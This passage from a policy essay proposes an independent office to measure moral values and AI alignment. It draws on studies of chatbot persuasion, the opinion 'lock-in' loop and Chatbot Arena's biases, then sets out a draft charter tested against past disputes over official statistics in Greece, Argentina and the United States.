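*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which a chatbot pushed people's ratings of immoral acts toward the middle of a nine-point scale. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Extreme ratings often drift toward the middle anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out, but their comparison scenarios had middling ratings from the start, which weakens the comparison. People's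 views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed less consistently, so a survey's result could depend on which question it includes.

As a rough calculation, suppose 40 percent of adults have one conversation like those in the persuasion study, and only the lasting effect of 1.9 points remains. The national average would then move by about 0.8 points. A national survey of 1,000 people would probably miss this change, because its margin of error is about 1.9 points if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. If people talked to the system so often that the immediate effect never faded, the average would move by about 5 points, and the survey would detect the change but not its cause. Most everyday conversations with chatbots involve no deliberate attempt to persuade, but people have far more of them.

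Public attitudes could also shift without anyone trying to change them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which an AI model learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and the users take this as independent confirmation. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's stated opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer if:

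(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 to cross the threshold. At or below it, the group finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so a large group doesn't automatically cross the threshold. Many moral questions may also lack a true answer of the kind the model assumes, though opinions could still converge in a similar way.

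The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in the messages narrowed among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of the older GPT-3.5. Diversity also tended to turn downward when a new model version arrived. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. What people type to a chatbot is also only a rough guide to what they believe.

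Such a loop could distort both moral indicators at once. Suppose the measurer scores an AI system by how closely its answers match public opinion. On some question the system's average answer is 70 and the public's is 50, a gap of 20. If conversations with the system move the public to 60, the gap halves and the system looks better aligned, although it hasn't changed. The measurer therefore shouldn't test the system against opinions it may have shaped.

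### Baselines, less-exposed groups and practices

Surveys from before chatbots became common offer a baseline, though the old answers aren't necessarily correct. If the same questions get different answers now, the measurer can at least tell when the change began, but not what caused it.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, went back much further, training AI models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st to stand in for the people of the time. In one of their simulations, an AI system and these models learned from each other. The researchers could then compare the resulting values with the actual course of history.

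This is a clever way to study two-way influence, but it would make a poor baseline for real attitudes. The people who left books and legal records were not typical of their time, and the project started from Llama 3 models, whose training data already included modern text. The project also counts movement toward later values as progress, which a measurer shouldn't assume.

Comparing people who use AI heavily with people who hardly use it would give more evidence about causes. If acceptance of some practice rose by 6 points among heavy users and by 2 among light users, the 4-point difference would be a first estimate of the AI's effect. But the groups probably differ in age and education. Heavy users also talk to light users, so if one of the light users' 2 points came from those conversations, the AI's direct effect on heavy users would be 5 points instead of 4.

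A randomized experiment would be better. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run one, since they can give different users different versions of a chatbot. The researchers also suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers. The measurer could require developers to give a small random group of consenting users a version that avoids taking sides on moral questions, and survey both groups. The experiment would miss any influence that had spread through the whole population, and people might disagree about which answers take sides.

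Measures of practices are harder to shift by talking to survey respondents. A count of people in forced labour doesn't depend on what anyone tells an interviewer about it. But AI can change behaviour too. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, while professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either on a new donation.

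A measurer would hesitate to call the extra donations moral progress if people had given because of false claims, even though the donations were real and a charity would reasonably welcome them. Counts of practices can also miss what people hide. But falsifying a practice index would at least require different people than falsifying an opinion survey, so publishing both is safer than relying on either.

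### Objections to a moral measurement body

Critics can fairly say that whoever decides which kinds of conduct count is legislating values. As part of the answer, an elected body could choose what to measure, as it does for European statistics, and the measurer would decide how. The measurer should also publish the components separately, so that readers can apply their own weights and the measurer doesn't have to choose them. Suppose system A scores 90 on honesty and 60 on refusing harmful requests, and system B scores 70 and 85. With equal weights B wins by 77.5 to 75, but if honesty counts for 70 percent, A wins by 81 to 74.5.

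This doesn't fully answer the objection, because anything left off the list becomes easier to ignore. Aragão and Linsi note that headline figures shape the outcomes they seem only to measure. If the list included honesty but not fairness, developers would probably work harder on honesty than on fairness. A government could also leave out surveillance because it itself uses AI for surveillance. Fixing the list for several years and requiring a public vote on every change would make such omissions easier to notice but wouldn't prevent them.

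Independence can also protect a measurer that does its job badly, as happened with Britain's labour force survey. A measurer may also gradually come to favour the companies whose cooperation it depends on. Chatbot Arena began as an academic project, but Singh and colleagues found that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while those from Reka, a small developer, appeared in at most 3.3 percent. They also found that the organisers had quietly stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues think some of these problems arose gradually through concessions to large developers.

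A measurer can be accountable for the quality of its work without taking orders about its results. Outside reviewers could examine its methods and errors after publication, and the second measurer could catch some of what the reviewers missed. A two-year ban on joining a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make scarce experts harder to recruit. These safeguards would not help much if the whole field made the same mistake.

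Attaching serious consequences to a measure makes it a target, but without any consequences it may have little effect. Letting the score influence the chance of an inspection, instead of deciding the outcome, could reduce this problem. A system that scored 90 might face a 5 percent chance of a full inspection, one that scored 80 a 15 percent chance, and one that scored 70 a 25 percent chance. Developers would then have less reason to aim just above a limit, because no single point would matter much more than the next. In Gujarat, auditors' readings clustered just below such a limit.

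The inspectors should use different tests from the measurer, so that gaming the measurer's tests doesn't prepare a developer for inspection. They should also belong to a separate body, because a measurer that imposed penalties would have a stake in its own findings. Developers would still gain from a higher score, but less than if permission to sell the system depended on it. The drawback is that honest developers would also have less incentive to improve.

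### A charter and three tests

The following draft puts these requirements into one paragraph:

The office alone decides how to test, when to publish and what to say about its results. A panel on which neither ministers nor developers hold a majority appoints its head for one seven-year term, and only a court may remove the head, for a stated cause. A levy fixed for the same seven years pays for the office. Developers and public bodies must give it the models, logs, training records and other data it requests. It publishes on dates announced a year ahead and runs every new method alongside the old one for at least a year. A second office in another country, with separate funding, repeats a random part of the work. No developer may use the office's test items or scores to train or select a model. Nobody may sue or prosecute its staff over figures or statements they made in good faith. Its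 advisory board may publish objections but has no vote on results.

In Greece, the right to data would have helped with the largest errors, if the hospitals had records to hand over. The last sentence would have removed the ground for Georgiou's conviction for breach of duty. But the protection for good faith would not have stopped the most serious charge, that he had deliberately inflated the deficit. That charge alleges bad faith, so prosecutors could still have pursued it for years. The charter therefore also needs a rule that, before any prosecution, a court must decide within six months whether there is evidence that the figure departed from the published method. Appeal judges found no case to try on this charge each time they considered it, so an early and final ruling would probably have ended the matter.

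In Argentina in 2007, the charter, like the European rules, would have protected Bevacqua only through the head of her institute. A second office abroad would have exposed the false index, as private estimates did, but it would not have changed what the government owed on its bonds. For that, the bond contracts would have needed a clause that switched to the second measure if the two differed by more than a set amount. A hospital that buys an AI system based on an official score could use a similar clause.

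Under the charter, Argentina's statisticians could have published the new index alongside the old one in February 2026. A government with enough votes could have repealed the charter first, but it would have had to do so publicly.

In the United States, the rule on dismissal would have kept McEntarfer in office if the courts had accepted such a limit on the president's power. A fixed levy would have protected the agency's budget, but a government-wide hiring freeze could still have left posts empty unless the agency employed its own staff. The president could also have called the figures rigged without dismissing anyone.

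The charter also would not have prevented the large revisions that made his accusation sound plausible. A body that measures AI will eventually find a fault in a test it has already used, and will have to publish a correction that some people will take as proof of fraud.
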